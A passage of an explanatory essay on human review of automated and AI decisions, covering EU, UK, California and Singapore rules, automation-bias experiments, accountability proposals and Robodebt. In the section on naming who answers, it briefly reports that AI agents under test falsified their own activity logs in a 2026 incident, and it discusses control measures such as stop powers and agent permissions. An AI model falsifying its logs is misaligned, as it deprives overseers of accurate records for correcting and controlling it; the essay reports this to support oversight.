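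The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found, for three of the four, that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber's failure to show this counted against it, which helped the drivers because they could not observe the reviews themselves.

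The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. At present, a company's claim that it needed to automate a decision can be weakened if a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, the change would have put Uber in a stronger position.

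The change may not become law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, a draft from the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Until the two sides agree, the existing article applies.

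### When the score is the decision

Article 22 seemed to leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA described its method to her only in general terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

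The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that a refused applicant might get no explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation under Article 22 if it had made no decision.

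Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score that determines the outcome can itself count as the decision, even if someone else signs off on it. If a vendor calculates the benefits office's recommendations and the reviewers nearly always follow them, an applicant could argue that the vendor has made the decision. The ruling concerned private contracts, so she would have to argue that it also applies to public benefits. It covers cases where someone "draws strongly" on a score, but the court did not say how often they must follow the score to meet that test.

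A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, but the office could compare it with the rate that proper review would produce. Suppose again that the AI system gets 6% of cases wrong and that a reviewer who examines a file properly catches 80% of the errors. Reviewers who examined every file properly would overturn 4.8% of the recommendations. If they averaged one minute a case by examining one file in ten and signing the rest, they would overturn about 0.5%. A tribunal that knew the system's error rate could infer from this difference that most of the reviews were nominal. But to know the error rate, the office has to recheck a sample of files with enough time for each.

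### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new provisions taking effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

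The wording makes a token signature harder to defend, but the Act does not specify how much time or information makes involvement meaningful. A minister can specify by regulation which cases count, and could in principle rule out one-minute reviews of long files.

The Act also now lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. These limits would cover many benefit claims.

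For other decisions, the change means that a person reviews the decision only after it is made, and only on request. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials. If refused applicants were equally unlikely to ask for human review, nobody would look at the other 95% of refusals. But the office would have time to spend far more than a minute on each refusal it did review.

### A doctor's decision in California

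California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI system, algorithm or other software tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances, as well as the patient's clinical history where applicable.

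The law's wording covers simple automation as well as AI, so an insurer with a system like Cigna's PxDx could not avoid it by showing that its software only matches codes. The list of what the doctor must consider is more useful than a general call for human judgment because a patient can ask whether the doctor opened her record, and the insurer can't easily say yes if the doctor spent only a few seconds on the claim.

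Software may still approve care without a doctor, so insurers can reserve their doctors' time for possible refusals. But California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions and no minimum time for a review, so a late decision can break the law, while a very fast review is only indirect evidence of a violation. The law also does not cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

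### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed list of what a human overseer needs. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

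Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a law. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. This is a modest aim, because someone who knows about automation bias may still have only a minute to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, the vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the head of the office decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

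The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using a system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". An applicant could argue that support includes enough time, but the office could reply that the article also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Mitchell and colleagues find this a common weakness in governance frameworks, which list what overseers must be able to do but give little detail on whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

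The Act offers an indirect way to protect review time. A provider may identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions required reviewers to spend ten minutes on each refusal, the benefits office would have to comply. A provider that sells its system as a way to save staff time has little reason to write such an instruction, though regulators or large customers could press for one.

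Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. If the benefits office copied the rule without hiring anyone, it would gain little, because each reviewer would have thirty seconds per case.

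None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to systems like the benefits office's from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

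The wait could be longer for the benefits office. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start, they apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one changes them. An office that installs its system in 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore use it for about three years before having to meet Article 26.

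The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that the people who use their systems were sufficiently AI literate, and now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 still requires overseers to be trained.

### One minute a case under each rule

The table compares what the rules would offer a reviewer with one minute per case.

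| Rule | Applies from | Time | Information | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | No minimum | Guidelines say she should consider all relevant data | Not mentioned |
| UK Act of 2025 | February 2026 | No minimum | Depends on what "meaningful" requires | Reliance on profiling counts |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027, or up to August 2030 for some public systems | No minimum | She must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Awareness of automation bias |
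| California's Act | January 2025 | No minimum, only deadlines | Doctor must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Not mentioned |

An applicant with a 40-page file would have the clearest complaint under the GDPR guidelines or a rule like California's. If the reviewer spent one minute reading the whole file, she would have a second and a half for each page, and the office could hardly claim that she had considered all of it. If she read only a summary that left out the landlord's letter, the applicant could show that nobody had considered the letter.

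Under the AI Act, the office might be judged more favourably than it deserves. It could show that its reviewers had completed a course on automation bias, had formal authority to reverse any recommendation, and had a working stop button. These measures do protect people, but Article 14 concentrates on whether a reviewer understands the AI system, and she can understand it very well without knowing anything about the family whose claim she is reviewing.

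No rule in the table deals directly with the order in which reviewers see cases, the number of alerts they receive or the options a form preselects. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires suitable "human-machine interface tools". A regulator could use that phrase against a screen like the one at Citigroup, where 711 warnings arrived in a single list. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could address caseloads and screen design.

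### Whether reviewers catch discrimination

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some stressed that officials could override an algorithm, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line reviewers.

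False reassurance could outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose the benefits office can buy a system that gets 6% of cases wrong or a cheaper one that gets 12% wrong, and it chooses the cheaper one because a person will check every case. With 4,800 cases a day, that system makes 576 errors. Reviewers who examine one file in ten catch about 46 of them, leaving 530, while the better system would have left 288 without any review.

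Green proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. His article appeared before ChatGPT and does not cover oversight of language models or agents, but later experiments on hiring and lending support his doubts about human oversight.

In the largest study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with some participants, AI experts and policymakers.

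Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system did more for applicants than human review did, because it made participants' choices less biased by gender. Participants' own prejudices still affected the result, however, and could make it less fair than the system's advice.

Discrimination, like the omissions in Gemma's summaries, often shows up only across many cases, because someone who rejects qualified women on the system's advice may have a plausible reason each time. Motivation also mattered, as participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the system. The choices in the experiment did not affect real applicants. Bank and personnel staff might take more care when their decisions do, or less if they are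 hurried.

A newer American experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found an even stronger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI systems that had different racial preferences. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases, so the bias seems to have come from the advice.

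The 90% figure comes from the most extreme condition, and the participants were not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues also found that people who took a test of their implicit associations before screening were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. Such a test may help, but nobody knows whether its effect would last through a day of 480 cases.

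Explanations are another popular remedy, but Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias. Together, the experiments make it hard to defend a rule that relies on the reviewer to correct a biased system. Review may still be useful for other errors, such as a wrong rent figure, which a reviewer can find by opening the right page.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose can be used to judge in advance whether a reviewer is likely to succeed. Whether she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and the right intentions depends on the system's technical design, her own abilities and state, and the environment she works in.

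At one minute a case, the benefits reviewer has some causal power, because she can grant or refuse each claim. She has little epistemic access, because she does not have time to read the file. Her self-control probably declines over the day as she approaches her 480th case. She may start the day with excellent intentions, but if her manager rewards closed files and has to approve every override, she has good reasons to agree with the machine.

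The laws cover these conditions unevenly. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act address the power to override and knowledge of the system. They barely deal with the reviewer's motives, even though participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their employers' interests first. Training might not change that, so a regulator would do better to examine how the office measures and rewards its staff, as the Minnesota court did when it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over care coordinators' performance records.

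One weakness of the conditions is that they set no thresholds, such as whether a reviewer needs five minutes or ten for enough access to the facts. An office would have to find out by testing, for example by planting known errors in files and measuring how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. Such tests could provide the evidence Green demands before adoption. The office would then have to publish the results or show them to a regulator, since it would otherwise be tempted to choose the speed first and call it sufficient.

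### In defence of review

Even poor review catches some errors. At one minute a case, the benefits office's reviewers still correct 23 wrong decisions a day, or 5,750 over a working year of 250 days. Any one of those corrections could let a family keep its flat, even though reviewers miss most of the wrong decisions. Call workers in Allegheny County also rejected many of their system's false alarms, though fewer than half.

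A reviewer also gives people someone to talk to. The Uber drivers complained partly that nobody had heard them, and a hearing can bring out facts missing from any system, such as a landlord's letter that was lost in the post. This argument is strongest for review after a decision, when the person affected can take part. It is much weaker when a reviewer signs a file without contacting anyone, because the applicant may never learn that there was a reviewer.

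Institutions can improve review. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught nearly twice as large a share of hidden faults after seeing their earlier results. An office could give its reviewers the same kind of feedback, along with fewer cases and the original files. Critics who would abandon review because it is done badly would have to say what should replace it. Green's alternative of checking the system before anyone uses it is valuable, but it cannot catch problems in individual cases, such as an applicant's missing letter.

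A harder objection is that nominal review is acceptable as long as AI makes fewer mistakes than humans. If a system gets 1% of cases wrong and a careful official gets 6% wrong, adding a reviewer may seem like a waste of money. Naito replies that where errors do serious harm, the total number of failures matters, and volume can grow faster than the error rate falls. At the benefits office, a 6% error rate on 480 cases a day means about 29 wrong decisions, while 1% on 4,800 means 48.

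This reply is only partly convincing. Each applicant is a sixth as likely to get a wrong decision under the new system, and an office that decides ten times as many cases presumably helps more families. But the 48 people with wrong decisions still need a way to get them corrected, and a nominal reviewer does not give them one. If the system is that accurate, the office could stop pretending to review every case and move its staff to refusals and complaints.

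### When no single output is there to review

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a person who accepts or rejects a single output, such as a score or a recommendation. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen clearly studied opaque models built for one task, such as risk scoring, and 11 studied general-purpose models such as chatbots. Fifty described their system too vaguely to classify, and none of the 91 studied AI agents.

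The absence of studies on agents is partly due to how the review chose its papers. It selected the most cited papers from each year, and research on agents is too recent to have many citations, so some studies may exist outside the sample. But policymakers who rely on the best-known research will find little about overseeing an agent in a public office, and they could easily apply findings about risk scores to a very different task. In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion was already broader than the system studied could support.

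The difference matters because an agent's work has no obvious point for human review. Suppose an agent at the benefits office asks an applicant for a bank statement, sets a deadline of five days, receives no reply and closes the claim. The closure follows from the rules, so a reviewer who checks only that last step will approve it. The harmful choice was the short deadline, which the agent set a week earlier in a routine letter. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to either follow the agent's actions as they happened, which risks approval fatigue, or limit beforehand which deadlines it could set.

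Article 14 suits this kind of work fairly well because it requires that people be able to monitor a system and interrupt it while it runs. Article 22 of the GDPR fits less well because it protects people against a "decision", and the applicant would have to persuade a court that the five-day deadline was one. The SCHUFA ruling might help her. The judges treated an earlier step as the decision because the final one depended so heavily on it.

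Applicants may use agents too, and the typology warns that these could send public bodies far more requests than people do now. If an agent made it easy to claim housing support, many families who are entitled to it but give up on the forms would apply. The ten reviewers would then have even less than a minute for each application, unless the office hired more staff or decided which cases a person needs to see.

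## Naming who answers

Somebody at the benefits office switched on the agent and let it choose deadlines, including the five days it gave an applicant to send a bank statement. If the office had recorded the name of whoever did this beforehand, the tribunal would know whom to question, even though nobody reviewed the letter. Some laws and proposals assign responsibility to a named person or a firm before any harm occurs. They go further than the AI Act's duty to assign overseers, but they differ in whether the person or firm must explain the decision, pay for the harm or be able to stop the system.

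### A name, a stop and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They propose three measures, mainly for the companies that build the most advanced models.

The first safeguard is to name a person who answers for each consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, the company records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. The record therefore shows who overrode a warning. The company later adds the outcome. An independent supervisor reads the full record, while the public sees a summary that names the decision-maker but not the challengers, so that junior staff can object without fear of retaliation.

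The record has to cover earlier decisions as well as the final one. At the benefits office, the most important entry would be for the day the head agreed to take 4,800 cases with ten reviewers. It would show that the office had only a tenth of the time it needed to review them properly, and what the reviewers said about that shortage.

AI agents need a further entry because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who wrote it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would keep each agent's activity log, because agents under test falsified their own logs in the 2026 incident at OpenAI.

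Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, like Bovens, that a record does not provide accountability unless it can have consequences: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." Staff can also log a challenge after the decision, which proves that someone listened but not that the objection could have changed the decision. They therefore want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge.

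The second measure is a supervisor with the power to stop a company's actions. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but an evaluator who can only inspect and publish findings is still an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own supervisors. The supervisors could halt actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a set capability level or letting agents work outside a test environment.

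Rosenbacke and colleagues use bank supervision as both a model and a warning. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore treat a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

The third measure is a pair of published figures for each new generation of a system. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team takes to finish a review whose contents it fixed in advance. The comparison is a warning rather than a limit, because checking does not have to be faster than building. The main concern is "review debt", which grows when a company moves to the next version before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last one. Each company would also publish a rule for what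 it must finish before the next step. People would set this rule while they were calm, as they do with rules for trading halts.

Suppose a vendor updates the benefits office's software every two weeks and a team needs five weeks to check a version. In a year the vendor releases 26 versions and the team checks about 10. Three teams could check all 26, but each check would still end after two newer versions had gone into use. The only way to prevent that would be a rule that no version goes into use until it has been checked, which would slow the vendor down.

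Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish for now. Contracts giving an outsider the power to stop would come next, followed by laws. Until then, nobody outside a company can stop anything and nobody has to pay, so the proposal starts with the part that they themselves warn is insufficient. They defend this by listing fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, almost all of which began as a single rule. But the list can't show how many single rules never developed further. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

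### Senior managers in British finance

In British finance, named senior managers answer for specific areas of a firm. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) dates this regime to 2016, when confidence in financial oversight was low after the banking crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her, but it must prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

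A case at the bank TSB, which involved ordinary software and not AI, shows what it can mean for a named person to answer for a system. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier. The PRA examined work he had had time to do before the move, so he could be held responsible without having written the faulty system or watched it fail.

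The regulators apply the same regime to AI and have not written separate rules. They have not created a specific senior-manager responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is accountable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A bank that uses AI to approve loans could name its head of lending or its head of technology. If the bank doesn't clearly divide responsibility between them, each can say the other was responsible, and the problem of many hands returns even though the regulators have both names on file.

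Respondents to a consultation summarised in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) considered existing governance and the Senior Managers regime sufficient for AI. By early 2026, a parliamentary committee had concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI risks. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

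In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. The review found the framework sound but expected more pressure on it as systems become more autonomous. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the review's five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI helps when a person asks. At the fourth, AI prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps. At the fifth, AI acts while a person monitors. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the regime is generally considered robust where AI supports human decisions. The FCA still has to clarify what steps are reasonable for a manager whose system makes thousands of decisions that nobody reads, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

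On 19 October the FCA issued examples of good and poor practice in consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). A month later the lawyer David Rundle complained that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or use agents. The government wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability.

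### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use agents. The framework advises them to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, make people meaningfully accountable for it, test and monitor it, and prepare the people who will use it.

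The framework divides duties among everyone in the chain, including the developer of the underlying model, the supplier of the agent, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it. The deploying organisation should decide when an agent needs human approval, such as before a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. It should also check whether those approvals still work, since automation bias can weaken them.

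This suits the case of the five-day deadline better than a rule about final decisions would. The benefits office would have to ask beforehand whether the agent may set deadlines at all, and could fix a minimum of three weeks. But an organisation that ignores the framework faces no penalty under it, and an applicant can't use it to demand compensation, so her rights depend on other law.

### Who pays in California and the EU

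Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, neither a hospital nor the company that sold it the software could use this defence.

AB 316 does not automatically make the hospital or the software company liable. The injured person still has to prove her case, and a defendant can argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the fault. The law therefore deals with Nissenbaum's third barrier, the computer as scapegoat, but does much less about the first, because the hospital and the software company can still blame each other.

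The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to win. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

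The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a patient injured by defective diagnostic software could claim under it, but a family that lost rent money because a summary left out the landlord's letter probably could not.

A second law might have helped that family. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered claims based on someone's fault, so it could have applied to more kinds of loss where national law allowed people to sue for them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims still depend on each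 country's rules.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Who pays | Who must explain | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' measures | Proposal | Nobody, until a contract or law sets a penalty | The named decision-maker | A supervisor, once a contract grants the power |
| UK Senior Managers regime | In force, under reform | The firm, and a manager who failed to take reasonable steps | The firm and the manager, to the regulator | Managers with the authority; regulators can restrict the firm's business |
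| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Depends on other law | The organisation and the people it assigns | People at approval points the organisation chooses |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Any defendant a court finds liable | Defendants, during a lawsuit | Gives nobody a new power |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | Usually the manufacturer or importer | The manufacturer, if a court orders disclosure | Gives nobody a new power |
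| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, is a hard test for naming who answers for a system, because everyone knew which ministers and department heads were in charge. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated program that did not use AI compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records and calculated debts from the difference.

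The error was in the arithmetic. Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The program divided that total evenly. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job and then claimed benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The program would calculate

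A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

and conclude that she had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit was A$550 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid A$450 each time, or A$5,850 in all. She owed nothing. The calculation works for someone with a steady income all year, but many people on unemployment benefit have had gaps between jobs.

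Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had also investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme left this work to the recipients. The agency wrote to them, telling them to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the program used the average, and the agency could then demand the money without an official examining the evidence. Before the scheme, the agency had handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At the scheme's peak, it started about 20,000 a week.

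In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that using averages this way was unlawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency accepted these rulings in individual cases and did not appeal, so no higher court had to rule on the method, and the agency kept using it on everyone else. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as a test case reached the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

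A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer mentioned needing new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, had described the omission as an oversight. Holmes found that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew the minister wanted it. In a sealed chapter, the inquiry also referred several people for possible further action.

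The personal consequences were slow and mostly light. In September 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. He named Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, but had no power to penalise people who had left. The national anti-corruption commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people the inquiry had referred to it. The commission's inspector then found that its head had not properly removed himself from that decision despite a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate.

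The public paid most of the financial cost. The government promised in 2020 to refund A$721 million and agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The people responsible for Robodebt could be named, but nobody who knew the scheme was unlawful had both the power and the will to stop it. The lawyers could only advise, and the tribunal could cancel only one debt at a time. The scheme was halted five years after the first legal advice. The records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose might have shortened this delay, because the lawyers' objection and the name of whoever overrode it would have gone to an outside supervisor with the power to act. But officials who left the legal problem out of a Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a record too, so the supervisor would also have needed access to the lawyers' original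 advice.

### When the name attracts the blame

An institution that must name someone as responsible may choose the most junior person available. If the benefits office records each reviewer as the owner of her 480 daily decisions, it makes her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the failures of a system she has little control over.

The measures for naming people can reduce this risk if they name the person with the power, in this case the head of the office, who chose the caseload and can change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviews to judge the decision rather than its result. If things went badly, the record would help protect someone who had disclosed the evidence, stated her doubts and answered warnings in writing, but not someone who had ignored a warning without giving a reason.

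Fear of blame can still distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A head of office who expects to see her name in the newspaper for paying a fraudulent claim, but never for refusing an honest one, has a reason to refuse more claims. Whoever keeps the record would need to follow up wrongful refusals as carefully as wrongful payments. Naming one person is also rarely enough after a large failure. An inquiry that stopped at either Campbell or Morrison would have missed the other.

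### Money without reasons

Liability has a different weakness, which is that people can be compensated without learning what happened. The Australian government settled the Robodebt class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, without admitting liability. The A$112 million settlement came to about A$280 each for some 400,000 people, before legal costs. Because the case was settled, officials did not have to explain at trial what they had known. The public got most of that explanation from the Royal Commission, which a new government set up almost two years later. If the old government had won the 2022 election, the inquiry might not have happened.

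Compensation still matters to someone who has been paying off a debt she never owed, and she may prefer to receive money this year than wait three years for an explanation. Strict liability also gives a manufacturer a reason to make its product safer, even if no individual feels responsible. The disclosure rules in the EU directive may also reveal some facts, but only those relevant to the claim, and a settlement can end the process before the public sees them.

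We shouldn't expect one lawsuit both to compensate victims and to explain who made the decision and what has changed. A public body could pay victims quickly and still have to publish that explanation separately. The two tasks also need different people, since the treasury can pay for Robodebt but can't explain why nobody acted on legal advice from 2014.

### More governance and less control

If the benefits office responded to all this by appointing an AI ethics committee, a risk officer, a data governance team and an outside auditor, each with a named head, it might become harder to find anyone who can switch the agent off. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that when systems are complex, growing regulation can make an organisation more visibly governed while its control over its AI systems declines.

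Frimpong distinguishes governance formalisation (committees, policies and compliance roles) from governance control, the ability to change or stop a system. Regulation can create a gap between the two in four ways. First, departments divide authority until none has enough of it. In a bank's lending system, for example, the technology team handles infrastructure, lawyers manage liability, compliance staff interpret the rules, a data team oversees records and operational managers carry out the results. Second, committees become symbolic because they can advise but not veto. Third, control moves to outside vendors, who update systems that the organisation cannot fully inspect but must still answer for. Fourth, procedures prevent people who do have authority from using it.

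Frimpong proposes this on the basis of existing theories of organisations, tests none of it, and does not suggest that it happens everywhere. Parts of it have simpler explanations. Many organisations rent AI systems from vendors because building their own would be expensive, and renting means they lose control of the details with or without regulation. A fair test would compare similar organisations before and after a new rule and measure how long each takes to stop a faulty system.

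The effect of extra layers probably depends on what each one is allowed to do. Suppose five departments watch the agent, and each independently has a 90% chance of recognising a serious fault. If all five must agree before anyone can stop the agent, the chance of a stop is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any one of them can stop it, the chance is above 99.99%.

Under the second arrangement, if each department wrongly sees a serious fault in 2% of sound updates, at least one of them will stop about 10% of those updates. The office can tolerate this if pauses are short and someone has a deadline for resolving them, but not if every false alarm leaves families waiting for rent. Real departments also share information and assumptions, so they would tend to miss the same faults, and adding more of them would help less than the calculation suggests.

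Frimpong's first proposition predicts that regulatory pressure will spread operational authority more thinly. The Senior Managers regime fits this prediction poorly, because it requires firms to assign responsibility to particular people. Yet the government is now cutting the regime back because of its burden on firms, so even a rule meant to concentrate responsibility can accumulate procedure. Robodebt fits the idea of symbolic governance better, since lawyers and a tribunal objected to the scheme but could not stop it. But too much regulation did not cause that failure. The law set out how to calculate income, and officials did not follow it.
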